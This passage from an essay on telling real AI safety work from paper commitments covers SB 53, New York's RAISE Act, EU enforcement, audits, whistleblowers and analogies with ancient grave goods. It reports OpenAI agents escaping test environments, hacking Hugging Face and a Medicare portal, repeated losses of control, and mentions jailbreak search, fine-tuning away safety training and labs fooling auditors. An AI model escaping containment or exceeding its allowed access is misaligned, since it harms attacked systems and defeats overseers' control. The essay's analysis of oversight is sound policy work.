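Mowshowitz agrees that the actions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several of them. Most of the actions were also not promises, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's values than of whether it does what its documents say. Refusing Chinese customers, for example, may show that a company will give up money for a principle, but not that it will keep its word when a safety document becomes inconvenient. Only the filters clearly show that, because the policy required them.

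Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale in history, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Any damage to its reputation did not prevent the sale, and other developers deciding what to do with their own promises will have noticed. Investors did not seem to mind the weaker policy, though some may have disliked it and bought anyway, and others may have preferred a company without such a promise.

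## How can an outsider tell real safety work from a document?

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its weaker policy, so outsiders need other evidence of whether a developer does what it writes. They can look for specific and dated claims, results that could have come out badly, access for outside testers, audits of daily practice, protected whistleblowers and legal penalties. The earlier checks in this list are usually easier for a careless developer to fake than the later ones, although a law with small fines may constrain one less than a good tester does.

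### Claims that somebody could prove wrong

A statement like "we take biological risk seriously" is too vague to be proved wrong, but a developer can be proved wrong if it names the test, the model version, the date and the pass mark. These details don't prove that the work happened, but journalists, customers and former employees can compare them with what they know. A developer that did the work already has the details, while one that didn't has to invent them and risk being caught by a reader who knows better.

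Anyone with an internet connection can compare a company's safety promises with its system cards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's SB 53. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, looked for the tiers in the system cards of the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, and found none (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

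OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that alone wouldn't show that it had complied. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks.

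The watchdog could make its case only because OpenAI had promised four categories and three tiers. If OpenAI had promised "appropriate assessments", the watchdog would have had nothing to look for. A careless developer can therefore pass this check by being specific about easy things, such as the number of people on its safety team, and vague about the rest.

### Results that could have come out badly

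A test is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If safe models pass a test 90 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 80 per cent, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to only 53 per cent. If dangerous models pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 90 per cent.

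Specialists can often judge from a published description whether a test was hard, and anyone with access to the model can try to repeat it. It helps if the developer set the pass mark beforehand and reports what it changed after a failure. Otherwise, a careless developer can run twenty tests and publish the five best results, or retrain the model until it passes.

Even an honest and difficult test supports a narrower conclusion than developers would like. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare the problem with software testing. Even a simple program can run in too many ways to check them all, so testers must infer its reliability from a sample. If testers try 300 times to get weapons advice from a model and never succeed, the model could still give it in about 1 per cent of such attempts. With millions of users, that rate could lead to many harmful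 answers.

This estimate also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. Attackers look for whatever the testers missed, and researchers have automated the search for strings of text that break the safeguards of many models. Users can also retrain some models after release. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training. Red-teaming can support the claim that testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded, but not the claim that the model is safe.

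### When a developer reports its own failures

Some bad results come from real incidents rather than tests. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about itself, though alarming ones can also make its models look capable. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that the incidents happened, but less confident that OpenAI published them because it is careful.

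In the best-known case, OpenAI admitted to an attack that the victim already knew about. In July, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Once Hugging Face had the evidence, OpenAI gave up little by admitting to the attack, and less than it would have by publishing an incident that nobody else could have discovered.

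An outsider can also look at how soon a company discloses an incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld a warning from the people who most needed it, and if it took months to notice, its monitoring was poor.

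The published list of 19 cases also looks incomplete. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Subtracting 19 from 80 wouldn't reliably give the number of missing cases, because one published case might cover several losses of control and the two counts may use different definitions. But 19 is best read as a minimum. A longer list isn't necessarily a worse sign, since a developer that never monitors its agents will have no incidents to report.

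A developer may also exaggerate a danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival. A lab that receives an alarming report may suspect that its rival exaggerated the danger to slow the lab down. Labs that share evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in all the evidence they share.

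The model also has a trap in which both labs, afraid of losing their place in the race, wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. These are theoretical results about competitors, not findings about real labs, but they are a reason to want labs to publish the tests that found nothing along with the frightening ones.

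### Letting outsiders test the model

Outside testing before release is evidence about both the model and the developer that allows it. Government institutes in the United States and Britain and private groups such as METR now do this testing, usually under voluntary agreements. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to report how far they were involved with each model. It doesn't require the developer to allow outside testing, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no third party was involved.

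The testers may not be looking at the right model. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage imagines a lab that deceives its auditors by choosing which model to show them. He also mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but not on the road. A careless developer can undermine testing in more ordinary ways, such as giving testers three days, choosing a friendly firm that wants more business, or keeping the right to approve the report.

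Tests of a finished model also miss what happens during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during such experiments. An outside tester could have found that the released version behaved well.

### Auditors who look at the work

An audit of practice covers the developer and not just its product. Auditors read the logs, interview staff and compare what happened last month with what the policy required, which is the most direct way to find decoupling. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing was under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. An auditor with the monitoring records could have checked before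 the attack whether anyone was monitoring the agents.

Auditors need the developer's consent or a law that requires it to give them access. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures. SB 53 requires internal governance but no independent audit of compliance. A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would go further and place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

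A careless developer can pass an audit by keeping good records. Many auditors may only check that a procedure exists, as the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor and decides which teams the audit covers, it may not need to falsify anything. Auditors who work inside the company all year would be harder to prepare for, though they may come to share the company's views.

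### Employees who can speak up

The people who run the tests know whether the tests took place. Protecting whistleblowers carries very little risk for a careful developer, because its staff have little to report, but could do a careless one great harm. If 20 employees know that a test result is false and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 64 per cent.

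SB 53 forbids frontier model developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

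These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a faked result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the late amendments. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics wanted stronger safeguards.

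The reports are also confidential. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary, so a customer may never learn which developer an employee complained about. A careless developer can further reduce the risk of exposure by giving sensitive work to contractors or splitting it up so that few people see all of it. Employees who own shares in the company have another reason to keep quiet.

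### How law makes a promise binding

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) writes that under SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

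A developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the act makes it illegal to break a promise but not to weaken one in this way, a careless developer has a reason to weaken its promises before it would break them.

Deadlines are harder to avoid. A large developer now has to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases a model, so it would struggle to repeat Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling a release experimental would exempt it only if its main purpose were to develop or evaluate the model.

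Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the duty is narrow. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the damage comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines with thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The state concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the Medicare breach probably would have too. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That request is weak evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, because the company had just been publicly embarrassed and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

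No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 yet. When California sued OpenAI in November, the front page of its complaint cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusation as one of deceptive safety claims. If the state wins on that claim, a developer's published assurances could bind it much as advertising does, even where no AI law applies. The state also wants a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it tests models and might cost far more than a fine.

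New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is still hiring staff to enforce the act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November. Illinois has passed a similar law.

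The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's exemption for research covers such testing, which would put it out of the Commission's reach and might leave the most dangerous stage of development the least regulated.

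For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine is $600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A month's head start on a competitor is probably worth more than either Californian figure, even if the developer were certain to be caught. A careless developer could therefore pay the fine and carry on, unless repeated violations, lawsuits and bad publicity together outweighed the gain.

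### A model of promises with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled developers who may choose whether to promise safety but face a sanction if they break the promise. Two developers race through about 100 steps of work for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost at each step. An unsafe one avoids that cost and moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

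At a speed of 1.5, the developers do better overall by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, self-interest alone leads them to act safely. Between those figures, both would gain if both acted safely, but they cut corners anyway.

Before the race, each developer can offer to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both offer. If a developer then cuts corners, its rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes may also slow itself. If the punishment takes away a full unit of speed, a developer that breaks the agreement drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and is slower than a safe developer. Developers that refuse to offer face no punishment, but they can't exploit those that wanted an agreement, because those developers also cut corners when they don't get one.

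Han and colleagues compared voluntary safety promises, backed by sanctions for breaking them, with punishment of all unsafe behaviour. In the middle range of risk, the promises generally produced less unsafe behaviour. In the low range, they still let developers take beneficial risks, whereas effective punishment of all unsafe behaviour made developers too cautious. The sanction was essential, because when punishing a developer for breaking a promise slowed the punisher just as much, some developers promised safety and then ignored the promise.

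The result depends on assumptions that favour voluntary commitments. The model assumes that whoever punishes can see who cheated, which outsiders usually can't. It also assumes that everyone who makes a promise makes the same one, whereas under SB 53 each developer writes its own terms. And in the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but harms no bystanders. The model favours risk-taking at a 30 per cent chance of disaster, but it counts only the developers' gains and losses. If the disaster were an epidemic, hardly anyone outside the race would accept those odds. The model gives stronger support for punishing broken promises than for keeping the promises voluntary.

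### Brundage's case for better signals, and the objections

Brundage, writing before the American election of November 2024, argued that governments and companies should treat credible signals as an urgent research problem. If developers can't show one another that they are taking precautions, each will suspect the others of cutting corners and do the same. He wanted outsiders to have good reason to believe that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that any turn towards harmful intentions would be visible early enough for others to act. He judged that no testing before release had come close to meeting this standard.

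He proposed working out what information outsiders need, tracking the computing power that large projects use, and paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false safety claims, as American regulators do for financial fraud. He also wanted high-profile trials of verification methods, modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. Verification can also preserve secrecy, as it does when inspectors visit chemical factories without revealing the owners' trade secrets.

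The most obvious objection is still that competitors may learn how a model works from the records that would prove a test was thorough. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence, and that a legal duty to disclose would mean no company had to disclose alone. SB 53 compromises by letting developers remove trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A careless developer could abuse this, but the text it kept could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit.

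Security is harder to reconcile with openness, because a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and a detailed test for weapons knowledge may teach some of that knowledge. Outsiders will have to accept an auditor's word on these subjects, so they will need to trust the auditor instead of the developer. AI is also harder to inspect than a chemical plant, because the same model can be used to write a school essay or attack a hospital.

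Inspections and long trials also take money and skilled people, which small companies find hardest to spare. A careful developer won't volunteer for a check that costs more than the resulting trust is worth, so outsiders can't infer from a refusal alone that a developer is careless. Brundage adds that a decisive signal may require a developer to give up flexibility it wants to keep. These problems don't defeat his argument for research, which would aim to develop cheaper checks that expose fewer secrets.

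### One claim in two wordings

A developer might publish this sentence: "We rigorously test our models for dangerous hacking skills and work with leading experts before release." It contains no date, pass mark or name. An employee who knew that the testing had taken one afternoon could hardly call the statement false, and a court would have trouble deciding what "rigorously" required.

The developer could instead write: "On 1 March we published a commitment not to release this model if more than 5 of 100 break-in attempts succeeded. From 10 to 28 March an outside firm made 100 attempts on networks of its own choosing, and 3 succeeded. The firm tested the version now on sale. It may publish all its results, including those for versions that failed, and may inspect our test logs. Employees and contractors may report errors in this statement to the attorney general."

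Anyone can check a web archive to see whether the limit was online on 1 March. The model could also have failed the test. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of such attempts would stay within the limit only about 6 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds in 3 per cent would stay within it about 92 per cent of the time. The firm chose the networks, so the developer couldn't train the model on them in advance. The firm can also publish failed versions, so outsiders would learn if the developer had kept retraining until the model passed. Staff know whether the dates are right, and if they aren't, a prosecutor could put a specific false statement before a court.

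A developer that did this work could write the longer version in an hour, but one that didn't would need the firm to lie or would have to find a firm that chose easy networks. Easy networks are the more realistic danger, so a customer should ask who the firm is and who else hires it. The longer claim also covers only the hacking skills of the version on sale. It doesn't cover how the developer contained its experimental versions during the tests, which is where OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face began.

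## Where does the comparison between tombs and AI developers fail?

A developer that publishes a precise claim about its hacking tests could be lying. For example, it could say that an outside firm made 100 break-in attempts when the firm made only 40. The carpenter who made Yuya and Thuya's solid wooden vase couldn't have lied in that way, because he wasn't reporting anything that had happened.

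This is one of several differences, and some weaken the comparison more than others. The comparison is most accurate about the outsider's position, because funeral guests and readers of a safety framework both have to infer something hidden from what an interested party chose to show them. It is much less accurate about what a copy can do, and it is almost useless as a moral guide.

### Open copies

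Most mourners probably knew a copy when they saw one. James Legge's translation of *Liji Excerpts* renders mingqi as "vessels to the eye of fancy". In *Building Ideas out of Wood*, Di Biase-Dyson lists awareness of the medium as one of the things that let a viewer understand an Egyptian funerary model. Someone who knows that a brewery is a model will ask what it represents rather than how much beer it makes.

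Readers of a safety framework have no such help in recognizing an empty one, because the developer presents it as an account of what the company does or will do, whether or not staff follow it. The comparison is seriously weakened because a false account misleads people, while a clay bell misled hardly anyone. Most replica grave goods are not a precedent for deception, so calling an empty framework a replica makes it sound more innocent than it is.

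But some ancient copies weren't openly copies. The resin-coated beads at Cova del Gegant looked like amber, and the family that buried them may not have known the difference. Similarly, a lobbyist may recognise a voluntary pledge as a formality, made as a courtesy to the government, while a parent takes it literally.

Google's framework has produced a disagreement of this kind. It commits Google to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model (*AI companies are testing the limits of their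 own safety commitments*). Most readers would call the jump in score a material increase, but Model Republic notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

Developers could be as open as the families who buried mingqi if they marked each sentence in their safety documents as current practice, a plan or a hope. Anthropic has partly done this by separating its own commitments from its recommendations to the industry.

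### Copies that have to work

A wooden vase had served its purpose once the mourners were satisfied, but a filter that exists only in a policy won't stop anyone from getting instructions for a weapon, even if everyone believes in it. Belief can even add to the danger, because people who trust a safeguard may take fewer precautions of their own.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries. One case is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

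This difference weakens the comparison more than any other, because a safeguard's whole purpose is to have an effect that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But the mourners might have said the same of their vases. If they expected a vase to supply the dead with oil, they would have thought it a failure if no oil arrived, though they had no way of checking. Nyord writes in *Taking Ancient Egyptian Mortuary Religion Seriously* that Egyptologists' conventional interpretations make Egyptian ideas about death seem contradictory and naive, which is a good reason to hesitate before saying what satisfied an Egyptian mourner.

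AI developers can check more than mourners could, but the absence of a rare disaster tells them little about whether a safeguard works. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year without a certain safeguard, and a 0.1 per cent chance with it. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is about 90 per cent without the safeguard and 99 per cent with it. An outsider who began with a 50 per cent belief that the safeguard was real should, after ten such years, raise that to only 52 per cent. People can therefore trust a safeguard that exists only on paper for a long time, much as they could trust an offering spell.

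For more common failures, developers could learn a good deal by comparing their documents with what actually happened, but many don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. It also cites research showing that even leading firms often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

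### What a cheap document can do

A document can change what people do, even though it can't block an attack. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any critical-level model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

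OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, when no model came close to the threshold. Writing it took few resources, but the measures that followed in 2026 took far more. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

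A written threshold is useful because it spares staff from having to start arguing about what counts as too dangerous when a valuable model is waiting. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch, and the shuttle exploded. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree beforehand that a concern will be decisive, rather than only permit people to raise it. OpenAI now has a small rule of this kind. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

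The framework may explain only part of the slowdown. OpenAI gave two reasons, the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack. It paused some research immediately after the attack, before reaching its conclusion about Astra, so it might have slowed down without any framework. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises them on safeguards. Still, OpenAI restricted Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion about the model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

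Documents can also help companies that don't trust one another coordinate. Economists use the term "focal point" for an obvious solution that people can settle on without negotiating, and Rosenstock notes that norms and laws can have the same effect. In August 2024 METR found that every developer's policy it studied used capability thresholds and tied them to protecting the model's weights and to safeguards on release. A company writing its first policy could copy that structure, and an employee who changed jobs would know what to ask for.

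Governments can also help to establish a norm. In October 2026 the White House and some leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It describes the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions open.

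Companies may still share a norm that they mostly don't follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has a separate category for problems where experts appear to agree on what to do but organisations fall short. A common format can also hide the differences between firms, as King and Lenox feared in the chemical industry. But a document can help people coordinate without showing how careful the company that wrote it is. If a careless company publishes a good threshold, its own staff and its competitors' staff can still cite it.

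Ancient rites could also coordinate people. When a man wept like a child for his dead mother, Confucius accepted that this was grief, but said it would be difficult to continue and that rules of ceremony had to be handed down. A sincere person's judgement may be better than any rule while that person is present, but it is hard to pass on.

### Sacrifice and safety theatre

Burying bronze takes it out of use, and the loss is part of the display. A family that dug the vessels up a week later would have shown much less. According to von Falkenhausen, some practical-minded Chinese thinkers objected to this waste of precious resources.

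Safety spending is meant to reduce danger, not to be a loss. Suppose one filter costs $1 million a year and blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, while another costs $20 million and blocks 60 per cent. A careful developer should buy the first. An outsider who judges developers by what they give up will prefer the one that bought the second, so developers will soon learn to buy expensive filters even when cheaper ones work better.

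Visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer are usually called safety theatre, and they can be expensive. A developer could employ fifty red-teamers and release the model on schedule whatever they found. Kroll and colleagues use the term "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" for practices that people carry out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes, and they include model-focused auditing and documentation among them. They also cite experiments in which one team member had to play devil's advocate. The role had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or when colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise.

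Theatre can include real evidence about the wrong thing. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX version had key differences, which nobody told the pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. Spelda and Stritecky describe a subtler case in AI, arguing that security practices built around tools such as red-teaming made developers' safety claims acceptable, although the tools could not guarantee safety.

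This difference weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because a display can be reliable without being wasteful. For example, outsiders can find out how well a cheap filter works by attacking it.

The comparison also fails because poverty can excuse a modest burial but not a weak safeguard. Confucius told a disciple that a poor son who could only wrap his parent's body and bury it at once, without an outer coffin, had carried out the rites of mourning, since he had spent what his means allowed. A weak filter lets through just as many dangerous answers whether a poor company or a rich one built it.

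### Sincere and wrong

The heirs who furnished a rich grave mostly had to show rank or wealth, but a developer has to show both that it means to be careful and that it knows how. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a developer is sincere, and that a sincere developer gets its safeguards right 60 per cent of the time. If insincere developers never get them right, the chance that the safeguards work is 42 per cent. Perfect proof of sincerity would raise that chance only to 60 per cent.

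Kroll and colleagues say that good faith is normal before an accident, and they recommend assuming that people in a failing organisation were doing their best with what they knew. Their examples include an American system for allocating care to high-risk patients. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used each patient's past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients spent far less than others on equivalent conditions, the system underestimated their needs. If the developers had published a statement that they took bias seriously, it would have been true.

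OpenAI's account of its monitoring may be another example. Before August 2026, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as its most advanced training runs and its own staff's use of its best models. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Its decision to extend the monitoring suggests that it no longer thought the narrower coverage was enough.

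*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer with its own framework chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and then judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. An incompetent developer that overlooks a danger will probably leave it out of the framework and can then truthfully report full compliance. The paper also argues that society should decide which risks are tolerable, and a developer would not settle that question by proving itself honest and skilled.

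The comparison can still hold despite the first part of this criticism if outsiders judge sincerity and competence separately. Competence is often easier to demonstrate. The turtle hunters of Mer demonstrated their skill by catching turtles, whatever their motives, and a filter that resists months of skilled attack shows that its builders were competent. Giving up sales is better evidence of sincerity. Dividing developers into careful and careless is too crude to capture both traits, but it still helps in working out when cheap documents mislead.

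### After the funeral

Mourners seal a tomb once, but outsiders can watch an AI developer for years, compare its releases with its promises, and in some places take it to court. This difference favours the developer, because repeated observation can make even a promise that took little effort to write somewhat binding.

But others could observe Chinese families after the burial too. In *Liji Excerpts*, a son who returns from his parent's grave stays out of his own room and lives in a mourning shed, where he sleeps on rushes with a clod of earth for a pillow, and his mourning lasts three years. In the terms used for AI signals, these are installment costs, and neighbours could have noticed if he stopped. The passage describes an ideal, so it doesn't show how many sons did this. Falkenhausen adds that after a ritual reform in about 850 BC, elite families dropped all ancestors except lineage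 founders from the regular sacrifices after five generations. The duty was long, but everyone knew when it would end, whereas developers can change the text of a promise whenever they like. The ability to hold them to it is therefore less valuable than it seems.

The comparison fails morally. Burying a clay servant in place of a person spared that person's life, but replacing an AI safeguard with a document may cause deaths that the safeguard would have prevented. The public needs the expensive safety work itself, and would still need it if every outsider were already convinced that the AI was safe.

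The killings at Abydos do suggest that we should ask who bears the loss behind any costly signal. The kings' heirs used other people's lives for their display. A developer that withholds a model to look careful loses sales, but if the model could have helped doctors diagnose an illness, patients lose something too. Their loss may be justified if it prevents a catastrophe, but it shouldn't count as the developer's own sacrifice.

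### Robbed tombs and closed companies

Archaeologists can study only what survives robbery and decay. If robbers took the bronzes from Tomb 16 at Yan Xiadu, someone who counted the surviving vessels would conclude that the family had buried only clay ones. The straw figures that Confucius preferred would usually have rotted away.

Secrecy affects the evidence about AI developers in a similar way, as the Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 show. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, Axios reported. All of them except Alibaba received failing grades. This may be because careless companies tend not to answer surveys, or because not answering makes a company look careless. The institute cites relatively strong transparency as one reason it ranked Anthropic first.

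The bias is probably worse for AI than for tombs. Damp soil destroys straw whether or not the loss makes the family look better, whereas a company that withholds a bad test result benefits from the gap. An archaeologist may also find the robbers' tunnel and know that something is missing. Companies seldom leave such a trace, which is why California's requirement that they describe what they cut from published documents is useful. But unlike bronze that robbers melted down two thousand years ago, withheld results can sometimes be recovered, because a court can order a company to hand over its records and a former employee can talk.

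Outside testers depend on AI companies to give them access voluntarily, whereas archaeologists don't need the goodwill of the king whose tomb they excavate. Someone quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said testers "have to stay on their good side" and blamed this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. A tester who publishes a harsh report may not get to see the next model.
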